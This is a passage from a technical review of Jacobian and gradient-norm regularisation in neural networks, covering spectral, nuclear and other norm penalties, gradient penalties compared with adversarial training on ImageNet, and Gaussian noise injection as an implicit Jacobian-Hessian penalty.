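On 300 MNIST digits, their logit-gradient penalty raised accuracy from 89.32% to 94.08%, much more than the 0.9 points that Hoffman and colleagues gained with the same number of digits. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because Hoffman and colleagues used one fixed penalty strength, but the networks and penalties also differ.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Bietti and colleagues chose the regularisation strength using 10,000 labelled validation images, ten times as many as they trained on. They say they assume a large validation set in order to study each method's potential. Varga and colleagues also used 10,000 validation images. Someone with that many labelled images would train on most of them, so these results show what the penalties can achieve with good tuning. A practitioner with little data should probably expect smaller gains.

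### Penalising other norms of the Jacobian

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values of J, so its pull on each singular value is proportional to that value. Other norms distribute the pressure differently. For J = diag(2, 1), the singular values are 2 and 1:

- The squared Frobenius norm is 5, and it pulls on the larger value twice as hard as on the smaller one.
- The spectral norm is 2. It pulls only on the larger value.
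- The nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, is 3. It pulls equally hard on both, so it tends to drive small singular values to zero.

A penalty on the spectral norm limits the network's response in the direction where it is most sensitive and leaves it free to respond in other directions. Yoshida and Miyato make this argument for individual weight matrices in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017). They did not test a penalty on the Jacobian itself because they thought it would take too much computation.

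Johansson and colleagues later found a computationally efficient way to penalise the spectral norm of J. They use power iteration, which multiplies a random input vector by J and then by Jᵀ, turning it towards the direction that J stretches most, without computing the full matrix. In a ReLU network, multiplying by J means passing the vector forward through the layers without biases, with each unit switched on or off as it was for the original image. They found one round accurate enough. For diag(2, 1), a starting vector at 45 degrees gives an estimate of 1.84 after one round, against a true value of 2. They report better generalisation than earlier spectral methods, which penalise an upper bound built from the weight matrices.

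A nuclear norm penalty favours Jacobians of low rank, so the output is sensitive to only a few directions in the input. Computing the norm directly requires a singular value decomposition at every training point. Christopher Scarvelis and Justin Solomon showed in 2024 that, if the network is a composition of two functions, one can avoid this by penalising the average of the squared Frobenius norms of their Jacobians instead. The method works because the nuclear norm of a matrix is the smallest possible average of the squared Frobenius norms of two factors whose product is that matrix.

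Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise the largest effect that any single input value has on the logits. If J has one row per class, this is the length of its longest column. (They use the transpose of J, so for them it is the length of the longest row, which is the two-to-infinity norm.) The penalty depends only on the input value with the largest effect, so it should discourage a network from relying heavily on any single one.

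Tsyganov and colleagues build their estimator on a 1989 method by Hutchinson, whose idea also underlies the random-projection estimate. The squared column lengths of J are the diagonal entries of JᵀJ. If z is a vector of random signs, multiplying each entry of z by the matching entry of JᵀJz gives this diagonal on average. They average the results of a few draws, pick the largest entry and compute the corresponding column of J exactly.

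They trained a 16-layer wide ResNet with data augmentation, three times per setting. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.5% with no Jacobian penalty, 75.7% with either the Frobenius or the spectral norm penalty, and 77.3% with their own penalty. On TinyImageNet, it was 57.8% with no penalty, 58.6% with the Frobenius norm, 57.4% with the spectral norm and 59.6% with their own, with spreads of up to 1.3 points between runs. The Frobenius penalty therefore raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points, far less than the 6.1 points that Varga and colleagues reported on TinyImageNet without augmentation.

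The gain on CIFAR-100 looks real, but it is less clear that it comes from controlling the most influential pixel. The estimator used only five multiplications per step in training, while on synthetic matrices it needed around 400 to become accurate, so it probably often picked a pixel that was not the most influential. The paper's list of training settings also omits the penalty strengths, so readers cannot tell whether the other norms were tuned equally well.

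The same experiments give an idea of how noisy the random-projection estimate is in practice. Tsyganov and colleagues report that the stable rank of J (its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm) was about 32 on CIFAR-100 without a penalty. At that value, the variance formula of Hoffman and colleagues implies that a single draw has a standard deviation of at most 20% of the true value, compared with 140% for a Jacobian of rank one.

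### A comparison of 960 small networks

In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) compared his own per-layer penalty, also called DREG, with dropout, weight decay, spectral normalisation (which limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix), an input-gradient penalty and no regularisation. He tested each of these six options with every combination of four activation functions, eight datasets and five random seeds, for a total of 960 training runs. The data included digits, text, heartbeat recordings and tables, some with added noise or wrong labels. All the networks were fully connected, with two or three hidden layers.

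DREG's penalty is

(1/L) Σ_ℓ Σ_i φ′(z_i)² ‖W_i‖²

where φ′(z_i) is the slope of unit i's activation function in layer ℓ, and W_i is the unit's row of weights. Each layer's term is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's own Jacobian, as in the contractive auto-encoder. Hoffman and colleagues object to per-layer penalties of this kind because they restrict the network more than a penalty on the input-output Jacobian does.

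| Method | Average accuracy, all data | Average accuracy, clean data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DREG | 76.70% | 77.61% |
| Dropout | 76.55% | 77.56% |
| Spectral normalisation | 76.43% | 77.11% |
| Weight decay | 76.37% | 77.47% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 76.36% | 77.41% |
| None | 76.27% | 77.39% |

The input-gradient penalty made almost no difference (76.36% against 76.27% overall, and 77.41% against 77.39% on clean data). Martnishn does not report the penalty's strength. In Varga and colleagues' experiments, the best strength ranged from 0.003 on CIFAR-100 to 50 on MNIST, so a single untuned value could easily have no effect.

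DREG ranked first, but Martnishn was testing his own method, which is a reason for some caution. Its lead over dropout and spectral normalisation was not statistically significant, although its lead over the other three was. He concludes that per-layer methods stand out from the rest, but spectral normalisation, which is one of them, did worse than no regularisation on clean data.

He also finds that DREG helps most when data are scarce. Its largest advantage over the average of the other options, 1.29 points, came on the smallest training set, 3,500 MNIST digits with 40% of the labels wrong. But it had no advantage on the third smallest set, 5,600 Yelp reviews.

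## Gradient penalties compared with adversarial training on ImageNet

In Hoffman and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the Jacobian penalty protected networks better than a weak form of adversarial training. Adversarial training perturbs each training image to raise the loss as much as possible within a small radius, then trains on the perturbed image. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) makes a much harder comparison, using ImageNet, a modern vision transformer and a strong adversarial training recipe from 2023. Its gradient penalty uses only unperturbed images. The penalty reached 51.6% accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images, while adversarial training reached 56.1%. Each batch took 63% as long with the penalty as with adversarial training.

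### Why a gradient penalty resembles adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss that any perturbation δ of size at most ε can cause. If ε is small, a first-order expansion gives

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + max δ·∇ₓℓ = ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ₓℓ‖\_\*

where each maximum is over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖\_\* is the dual of the norm that limits δ, meaning the largest value δ·∇ₓℓ can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. If the limit is on the ordinary length of δ, the worst perturbation points along the gradient, and the dual norm is the gradient's ordinary length.

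Image benchmarks more often limit the change in each pixel value to ε. The worst perturbation then moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, so the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this expansion to show that training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images is, to first order, the same as adding (ε/2)‖∇ₓℓ‖\_\* to the loss. In tests with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, gradient penalties and adversarial training gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and a network's average gradient norm nearly determined how vulnerable it was. But the test perturbations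 changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a third of the radius in the ImageNet experiment, and the first-order approximation is more accurate for small perturbations.

They also give a reason to expect ImageNet to be harder. In standard networks with random initial weights, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows like √d, where d is the number of input values. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the norm should start out about seven times as large. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the norm still grew with d after ordinary training, and only strong adversarial training removed this growth.

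### Earlier defences

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived double backpropagation as a defence on MNIST and two other sets of small character images. Their networks stayed fairly accurate on images perturbed to fool a different network, but did much worse on images perturbed to fool them specifically. The second test matters more if an attacker may know the model.

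Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, instead penalised the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian, in a second phase after ordinary training. They justify this with a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary:

distance ≥ (lead of the correct logit) / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

This is close to the corrected margin inequality of Sokolić and colleagues, but uses the Jacobian only at the example. On CIFAR-10, the smallest perturbation that fooled the network grew from 1.21% of the image's norm to 3.42%, compared with 1.23% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose from 88.79% to 89.16%. However, the adversarial training was an early form of the method, and the test uses the network's gradients to search for perturbations.

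Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, brought the penalty to ImageNet. They avoided double backpropagation by estimating the squared gradient norm from two values of the loss:

‖∇ₓℓ‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

Here d is the direction of the gradient, which the program treats as a constant, and h is a small step. On CIFAR-10, the best penalised network had an error of 18.5% when each pixel could change by 2/255, compared with 16.8% for a network adversarially trained at that radius. At 8/255 the errors were 58.7% and 46.0%. The paper gives the penalised network's disadvantage as about 5%, but that matches only the comparison with a network trained for the smaller radius. Against the network trained at 8/255, the disadvantage was 12.7 points. The penalised network had a much lower error on clean images (9.0% against 16.3%) and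 trained in less than half the time.

On ImageNet, the gradient penalty reduced the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's five best guesses) from 90% to 53% for adversarial perturbations of size 2/255. At 8/255, the error with the penalty was still 96%. Finlay and Oberman did not train an adversarial baseline on ImageNet because it would have taken too long, so the main comparison, between the penalty and adversarial training, was still missing.

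### The ImageNet experiment

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimise

0.8 ℓ + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225

The factor σ is the standard deviation used to rescale the pixels, so ε/σ is the radius in the network's input units. Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives ℓ + 1.5(ε/σ)‖∇ₓℓ‖₁, which is the first-order worst-case loss for a radius of 6/255. The penalty is therefore 1.5 times as large as the first-order term for the test radius of 4/255. It uses the gradient norm, whereas double backpropagation uses the squared norm, which concentrates the penalty on the images with the largest gradients.

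The network is a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows of the image. Both methods started from a network with ordinary pre-training and trained it for another 100 epochs. Adversarial training used three gradient steps to find each perturbation. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at three radii.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
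| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly better clean accuracy. Both methods lost more than six points of accuracy on clean images. They were almost equal at the two smaller radii, although the adversarial network was trained for 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 if trained for that radius.

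Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and training for 30 more epochs increased robust accuracy to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%. The resulting network is worse than the adversarially trained one on both measures.

How much computation the penalty saves depends on how many steps the adversarial training uses. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training, five for the penalty and eight for three-step adversarial training. By the same count, two-step adversarial training would need six, close enough to the penalty to have been an informative comparison. One-step training would need only four, but when they tried it, it collapsed partway through training, which the penalty did not. At epoch 57, the one-step version had 52% accuracy against the one-step attack it had trained on, but under 10% against a stronger one.

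The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet and a radius of 8/255. The gradient penalty gave 39.6% robust accuracy and 77.7% clean accuracy, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for adversarial training.

In another experiment, the authors trained the network to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edges in the image, as robust networks tend to do, without directly constraining the gradient's size. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy and 76.8% clean accuracy. The authors take this as evidence that edge-like gradients directly cause robustness. That is plausible, but the training may also have shrunk the gradients indirectly, and the authors don't report the resulting norms.

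### Smooth activation functions

The penalty worked much better here than in earlier studies, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the activation function. Swin Transformers use GELU, a smooth curve that resembles ReLU without the corner at zero. To test this explanation, they replaced the ReLU units in a pre-trained 50-layer ResNet with GELU or SiLU (another smooth curve), briefly retrained the network to recover its accuracy, and then applied each defence for 50 epochs.

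| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The change added about 23 points of robust accuracy for the penalty and one or two for adversarial training.

In a ReLU network, the gradient penalty jumps when a change in the weights switches a unit on or off. Between jumps, the derivative that the optimiser follows doesn't reflect how close a unit is to switching. With GELU, a unit's slope changes gradually, so the derivative does reflect this.

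Varga and colleagues saw no trouble from these jumps, and Finlay and Oberman made ReLU networks considerably more robust with a penalty. The jumps probably matter only when the penalty is strong enough to compete with adversarial training. Tuning may also explain some of the difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that even smooth networks collapsed if the learning rate was too high at the start or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. They used the same training recipe for all three activation functions, so ReLU networks might have scored higher than 6.8% with a recipe designed for them.

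### Where the approximation breaks down

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove an exact equivalence for a different kind of adversary. It tries to move the logits as far as possible, instead of raising the cross-entropy. Suppose every allowed perturbation stays inside one linear region of a ReLU network. The logits then move by exactly Jδ, and the largest possible movement is ε times an operator norm of J:

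‖J‖\_{p,q} = max ‖Jv‖\_q over all v with ‖v‖\_p = 1

The subscripts p and q specify the norms used to measure size at the input and the output. If both are the Euclidean norm, the operator norm is the spectral norm. The adversary finds its perturbation by passing a vector forwards and backwards through J, and in the limit of very large steps this becomes the power iteration that Johansson and colleagues use. Adversarial training of this kind is then the same as penalising the operator norm at each training example.

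Roth and colleagues infer that an input-gradient penalty should protect less well because it uses only one backward pass, which starts in a direction fixed by the loss. They expect the same of a Frobenius-norm penalty, which limits the largest singular value only indirectly. (They call the Frobenius norm the sum of the singular values, which is the nuclear norm, but their argument does not depend on this.) In their CIFAR-10 experiments, penalising the spectral norm of J made networks as robust as adversarial training did, at equal clean accuracy. The trained networks stayed close to linear up to the training radius, even though perturbations of that size cross many region boundaries.

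For cross-entropy, a single gradient gives the worst case to first order. Further steps help an attacker because the gradient changes between steps. Even if J is constant, g = p − e_y changes as the probabilities p shift. The first term omitted from the first-order expansion is ½ δᵀ(∇²ₓℓ)δ, which grows with the square of the radius.

On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the ratio C = ‖∇²ₓℓ‖₂/‖∇ₓℓ‖₂ averaged about 10,000 for the ordinary network and 2.2 for both robust ones. For a perturbation of length ‖δ‖, the second-order term is at most ½C‖δ‖ times the largest first-order change. With C = 2.2, this guarantees that the second-order term is below 10% of that change only up to a length of about 0.09. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1. Most directions have far less curvature than the worst one, so the first-order approximation can still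 be useful at that distance, but curvature at the image does not guarantee it.

The two robust networks also had the same average gradient length at the clean image (0.31), although their robust accuracy differed by 4.5 points. Along the path from a clean image to its perturbed version, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the network trained with the penalty, as one would expect from a penalty that acts only at the data points. Consistent with this, the accuracy gap grew with the perturbation radius, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Under a different attack, the gap stayed below 10 points at every radius up to 32/255.

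Finlay and Oberman turn the same point into a condition. Choose a loss ℓ and a level ℓ₀ such that the classification is always correct when the loss is below ℓ₀, and let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its linear approximation within radius ε. No perturbation of size ε can then change a correct prediction if

ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇ₓℓ‖\_\*

A gradient penalty reduces the right-hand side but does not directly control ω(ε). Finlay and Oberman argue that their finite-difference version also discourages a large ω, because it measures the loss a short distance from the image. In practice they can only estimate ω from samples, so the condition does not certify a real network.

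### Can a small gradient hide a weakness?

The main criticism of gradient penalties is that they may hide harmful perturbations from many robustness tests without removing them. These tests use the network's gradients to find the perturbations, and the penalties shrink those gradients.

For the one-dimensional classifier used earlier, with logits 5x and −5x, the slope of the loss at x = 1 is about −0.00045. The linear approximation therefore predicts that moving the input by 1, to the decision boundary at x = 0, raises the loss by 0.00045, but the true rise is 0.69. The gradient is tiny only because the model is confident. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw an extreme case in networks trained with defensive distillation, another defence of the time. On two datasets the gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the attack left the images unchanged. The networks looked robust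 but failed on images perturbed using another network.

A test can give misleading results for a ReLU network even when the network is not overconfident, because the function may be flat around an image and steep in the next linear region.

Published defences were often less robust than first reported. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and requires no tuning. They tested more than 50 published models with it and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10%. The early results for gradient penalties predate AutoAttack, so they deserve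 less weight.

The ImageNet result holds up much better. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several further checks:

- Doubling the number of steps in most of the attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points.
- Adding further attacks with different loss functions raised it by 0.08 points.
- Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.6% accuracy, while the same attack run directly on the penalised network left it with 54%. If the penalty had merely hidden useful gradients, the borrowed perturbations might well have done more damage.
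- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the radius grew, as it should for any real classifier.

These checks make hidden gradients an unlikely explanation for most of the 51.6%. They do not rule out a better attack, and the figure for adversarial training has the same limitation.

### Theory for new examples

A network may be robust on its training images but fragile on others. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the difference grew during training. Wu and Li (2024) try to bound this kind of failure for Jacobian regularisation in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*.

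They first replace the adversarial loss with something easier to analyse. For perturbations of limited length, the first-order rise in the loss is ε‖Jᵀg‖. The length of g is at most √2 under cross-entropy, so

ε‖Jᵀg‖ ≤ √2 ε‖J‖\_F ≤ ε/2 + ε‖J‖\_F²

The last step uses ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2. If the limit is on each pixel instead, the bound is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of J. Jacobian regularisation therefore minimises an approximate upper bound on the adversarial loss.

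The bound can be very loose. In the running example with J = diag(2, 1) and p = (0.9, 0.1), the first-order rise is 0.22ε when class 1 is correct, while the bound gives 5.5ε. Wu and Li acknowledge that the resulting penalty may be too strong. They drop the constant and multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor, so it may no longer be an upper bound.

The main result bounds how much higher this surrogate loss can be on new data than on the training data. The bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of the loss and of the Jacobian penalty. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions that training can reach can fit random signs. Unlike a bound on the ordinary loss alone, this one also covers the size of the Jacobian on new examples.

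Wu and Li's theorem bounds a first-order approximation of the adversarial loss, not the true loss. Its proof also uses a standard result that requires a set of functions chosen before seeing the data, but Wu and Li define their set by the average Jacobian norm on the training data. They suggest treating the set as fixed in the proof, which needs further justification. They do report that, on MNIST, smaller Jacobian norms went with better generalisation on both clean and perturbed images.

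### Robot policies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, apply the idea to vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. They fine-tune such a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it completes a task, and add a penalty on its sensitivity to what it observes:

average of min(‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², G)

Here s is the observation (with the instruction and history), π(a|s) is the probability of the chosen action a, and G is a cap. This is the input-gradient penalty with the model's own action in place of a correct label. If the policy chooses among a finite set of actions, the average without the cap is the Jacobian-Hessian trace, by the identity for labels drawn from p. (During training the actions come from a slightly older version of the policy, so the match is approximate.)

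The cap prevents a few very large gradients from dominating an update. But once the squared norm exceeds G, the penalty is constant, so it does not reduce the policy's sensitivity at the observations where that sensitivity is highest.

The theoretical argument for the penalty relies on a bound on the reward lost to noisy observations. The bound contains the product of the noise level and the largest allowed Jacobian norm, so a smaller Jacobian tightens it. It also contains a factor L^T, where T is the number of steps in the task and L is the most by which one step can amplify a small difference. With L = 1.1 and T = 100, this factor is about 13,800, so the bound gives a reason to use the penalty but doesn't predict how much reward a robot would lose.

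In the paper's experiments, the method was more robust than earlier ones across a range of robotic environments. The method also trains with noisy observations and actions and penalises abrupt changes in the policy between updates, so the improvement cannot be credited to the Jacobian penalty alone.

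## Training with Gaussian noise as a Jacobian-Hessian penalty: Camuto and colleagues, 2020

Gradient penalties measure a network's sensitivity only at the training points, which is probably one reason they fell behind adversarial training as perturbations grew. An older method is to train on copies of the inputs with random noise added. If the noise is small, this is nearly the same as adding a multiple of tr(JᵀHJ) to the loss. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended this result to noise at every layer and studied which functions the resulting penalty favours.

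### The second-order expansion

Let ξ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each input value, drawn independently. To second order,

ℓ(x + ξ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ξ·∇ₓℓ + ½ ξᵀ(∇²ₓℓ)ξ

Averaging over the noise removes the linear term. In the quadratic term, ξ_iξ_j averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of the input Hessian survives. As shown earlier, this Hessian is JᵀHJ plus the network's own curvature, weighted by the errors g. Therefore

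E ℓ(x + ξ) = ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) tr(JᵀHJ) + (σ²/2) Σ_k g_k Δf_k + O(σ⁴)

where Δf_k is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f_k/∂x_i² over all inputs. For the running example with J = diag(2, 1), p = (0.9, 0.1) and σ = 0.1, the trace term is 0.005 × 0.45 = 0.00225.

With half the squared error, ℓ = ½‖f − y‖², the gradient with respect to the outputs is f − y and H is the identity. The trace term becomes (σ²/2)‖J‖_F², which is ordinary Jacobian regularisation. So for regression, small input noise adds a Jacobian penalty and a term in the second derivatives of f to the loss.

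That last term is a nuisance. It can be negative, so a training algorithm that minimised it directly could lower the loss without limit by bending the function sharply wherever the errors are large. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it can be ignored near the minimum of a squared loss. (He credits the expansion itself to earlier work by Webb.)

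His argument uses the average label at each input, ⟨y|x⟩. Averaged over the labels, the extra term is

(σ²/2) Σ_k (f_k(x) − ⟨y_k|x⟩) Δf_k(x)

Without noise, the function that minimises the squared error is exactly ⟨y|x⟩. The noise adds terms of order σ² to the loss, so it moves the minimum by order σ². The bracket is then of order σ², and the whole term is of order σ⁴. This holds even if individual labels are far from the prediction, as long as they average out to it.

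The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to represent the average label, and it applies only near the minimum. Bishop stresses that the two penalties are different functions that share a minimiser, so they can move the weights in different directions earlier in training. The term is also small wherever the network fits the labels closely.

Bishop also treated cross-entropy with a separate sigmoid output y_k for each class. After the same simplification, the penalty (per unit of σ²) is

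½ Σ_k ‖∇y_k‖² / (y_k(1 − y_k))

The slope of a sigmoid is y_k(1 − y_k), so ∇y_k = y_k(1 − y_k)∇f_k and the penalty is ½ Σ_k y_k(1 − y_k)‖∇f_k‖². This is half the Jacobian-Hessian trace, because H is diagonal for separate sigmoids. The trace had therefore already appeared in the literature in 1995, in terms of probabilities instead of logits.

### Noise at every layer

Camuto and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to the input and to the activations of every hidden layer, but not to the output. Let J_k be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations of layer k, so that J_0 = J. Noise ε_k at layer k shifts the logits by roughly J_kε_k, and the total shift is the sum over layers. Because the noise at different layers is independent, the cross terms average to zero. The penalty is

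R = ½ Σ_k σ_k² tr(J_kᵀHJ_k)

averaged over the training examples, with k running from 0 to L − 1.

The derivation treats the network as linear, which removes the curvature term g_kΔf_k and its counterparts at the hidden layers. It also drops all terms of higher order in the noise. In *Explicit Regularisation in GNIs*, a blog post about the paper, Camuto explains that a regulariser whose sign changes from batch to batch gives the optimiser no consistent objective. That is a good reason not to use such a term as a penalty, but it does not show that the term is small when training with noise.

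The curvature term is not zero for ReLU networks, even though their second derivatives vanish almost everywhere, because noise can carry an input across a corner. For the function max(0, x), noise of standard deviation σ raises the average output by about 0.4σ at x = 0 and by almost nothing a few σ away. The share of inputs close enough to the corner to be affected is also proportional to σ, so the effect averaged over a smooth distribution of inputs is proportional to σ², the same order as the penalty.

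For classifiers, Camuto and colleagues further approximate the trace in an appendix by keeping only the diagonal entries of H. This doesn't change the trace when the gradients of the logits are at right angles, as in the running example, but it can otherwise. If both rows of J are (3, 0) and p = (0.9, 0.1), the true trace is zero because the probabilities do not change with the input, but the diagonal version gives 1.62.

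### The Fourier reading

A Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency, so a penalty on the squared gradient weights each component by its frequency squared. In one dimension, and ignoring constants,

∫ |f′(x)|² dx = ∫ ω² |F(ω)|² dω

where F is the Fourier transform of f. A wave that oscillates 50 times per unit length thus incurs 100 times the penalty of a wave of equal height that oscillates 5 times. For regression, Camuto and colleagues derive a version of this for every layer, which also accounts for the fact that real data are not spread evenly over the input space.

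Camuto and colleagues illustrate the result by training networks to fit a mixture of sine waves. Networks trained with noise or with the penalty R learned mainly the dominant low frequencies, while the unregularised network overfitted. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) asked what the Fourier reading implies beyond the penalty itself. For squared error, it adds no new prediction because it is the same quantity in other coordinates, but it makes clear which functions the penalty disfavours.

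The more distinctive claim is that layers near the output learn the smoothest functions. By the chain rule, J_k is the product of the derivatives of all the layers after k. The derivative of layer k therefore appears in k Jacobians, J_0 to J_{k−1}, so the first layer's derivative appears only in J_0. Camuto and colleagues plot the squared norms of the layer derivatives in a ReLU network. With noise, the norms decreased from the first layer to the last. Without noise, there was no such ordering.

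The NeurIPS meta-review points out that the terms for different layers are not independent, and asks what this means for which layers become smoother. A two-layer linear network f = w₂w₁x illustrates the difficulty. With equal noise at both layers and squared error, its penalty is proportional to

w₁²w₂² + w₂²

If w₁ = w₂ = 1, the penalty is 2. If w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the function is the same, but the penalty is 1.01, because the hidden activation is ten times larger and noise of a fixed size matters less. The same rescaling works in a ReLU network. Rescaling could therefore partly explain the ordering of the norms, with no change in how smooth the overall function is. Only the term for J_0 is unaffected by rescaling.

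### Sensitivity, calibration and flat minima

Camuto and colleagues ran their classification experiments with fairly small networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They compared networks trained with noise of variance 0.1, networks trained with R instead, and unregularised networks. As they added noise to the data, performance fell more slowly for both kinds of regularised network than for the unregularised ones.

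They also report that the regularisation produces large classification margins and better calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The paper presents these results as plots.

The trace alone probably does not explain the better calibration. Suppose all the weights of a two-class linear classifier are scaled up, and let d be the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the other at one example. J grows in proportion to d, so the trace is proportional to d²p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This rises until d ≈ 2.4, where p is about 0.92, and then falls, so the penalty discourages higher confidence only up to about 92% and encourages it after that. Adding actual noise always discourages extreme confidence if some noisy copies of the example cross the decision boundary, because the loss on those copies keeps growing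 with d. Some of the benefit for calibration may therefore come from the terms that the expansion drops.

In the third comparison, the regularised networks reached flatter minima, meaning that the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights had a smaller trace. This trace grew sharply during training for the unregularised network. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that such growth is typical of small learning rates and suggested repeating the experiment with a larger one, which might remove part of the difference.

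Another reviewer objected more generally that the similar effects of noise and R do not confirm the theorem, since almost any sensible regulariser might make a network smoother and less sensitive. The same reviewer doubted that a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.32) at every activation is small enough for the expansion, because each layer can compound the previous layer's errors.

Camuto and colleagues responded by measuring the size of the neglected terms at initialisation, for variances from 0.1 to 4.0, and over the first 100 training steps. The reviewer found these terms relatively small in the plot they supplied and changed the recommendation to accept. This is useful evidence about the start of training, but conditions then favour the approximation because the logits are small, so H is close to its maximum and the main term is large.

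### When the noise is not small

The approximation can fail badly once a network is confident. One case is the earlier classifier with logits 5x and −5x and a training example at x = 1, a distance of 1 from the boundary. The logits are linear, so the network's curvature is zero and any error comes from the higher-order terms of the loss.

With σ = 0.1, the trace term accounts for about 77% of the true rise in the expected loss. With σ = 0.5, it gives a rise of 0.0006, while the true rise is about 0.06, roughly 110 times as large. At σ = 0.5, about 2% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss is high, and the derivatives at x = 1 barely reflect this.

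This failure may well help generalisation. The Jacobian-Hessian trace shrinks where predictions are confident, but the effect of fixed-size noise shrinks much less if the noise can reach the decision boundary. Noise can also penalise functions that are flat at each training point and steep in between. If the flat regions are narrower than the noise, many noisy copies of the training points land on the steep parts.

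*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) combines input noise with the Jacobian penalty by evaluating the penalty at noisy inputs. A Taylor expansion shows that this also penalises higher derivatives, which do not have to be computed. In the paper's initial experiments, a model trained with both was more robust to Gaussian corruption of the input.

### The noise in the updates

R describes the average effect of the noise. Training usually draws the noise once per example at each step, so the gradient also fluctuates around its average. In *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2021), Camuto, Wang and colleagues call the average the explicit effect and the fluctuation the implicit effect.

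They show that the fluctuations in the gradient can be far from Gaussian even when the injected noise is Gaussian. The gradient for a weight is the product of an activation and a signal from the backward pass, and both are noisy. A product of two Gaussian variables has heavier tails than either variable. The distribution is also skewed, because activation functions such as ReLU are asymmetric. With linear activations, the skew disappeared but the tails stayed heavy.

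To study the consequences, they model the fluctuations with α-stable distributions, which are Gaussian at α = 2 and have heavier tails as α decreases. In a one-dimensional simulation with two minima, this noise caused the optimiser to spend most of its time at points shifted away from the minima. The shift was larger when the tails were heavier, and at α = 1.1 it also grew drastically with the skew.

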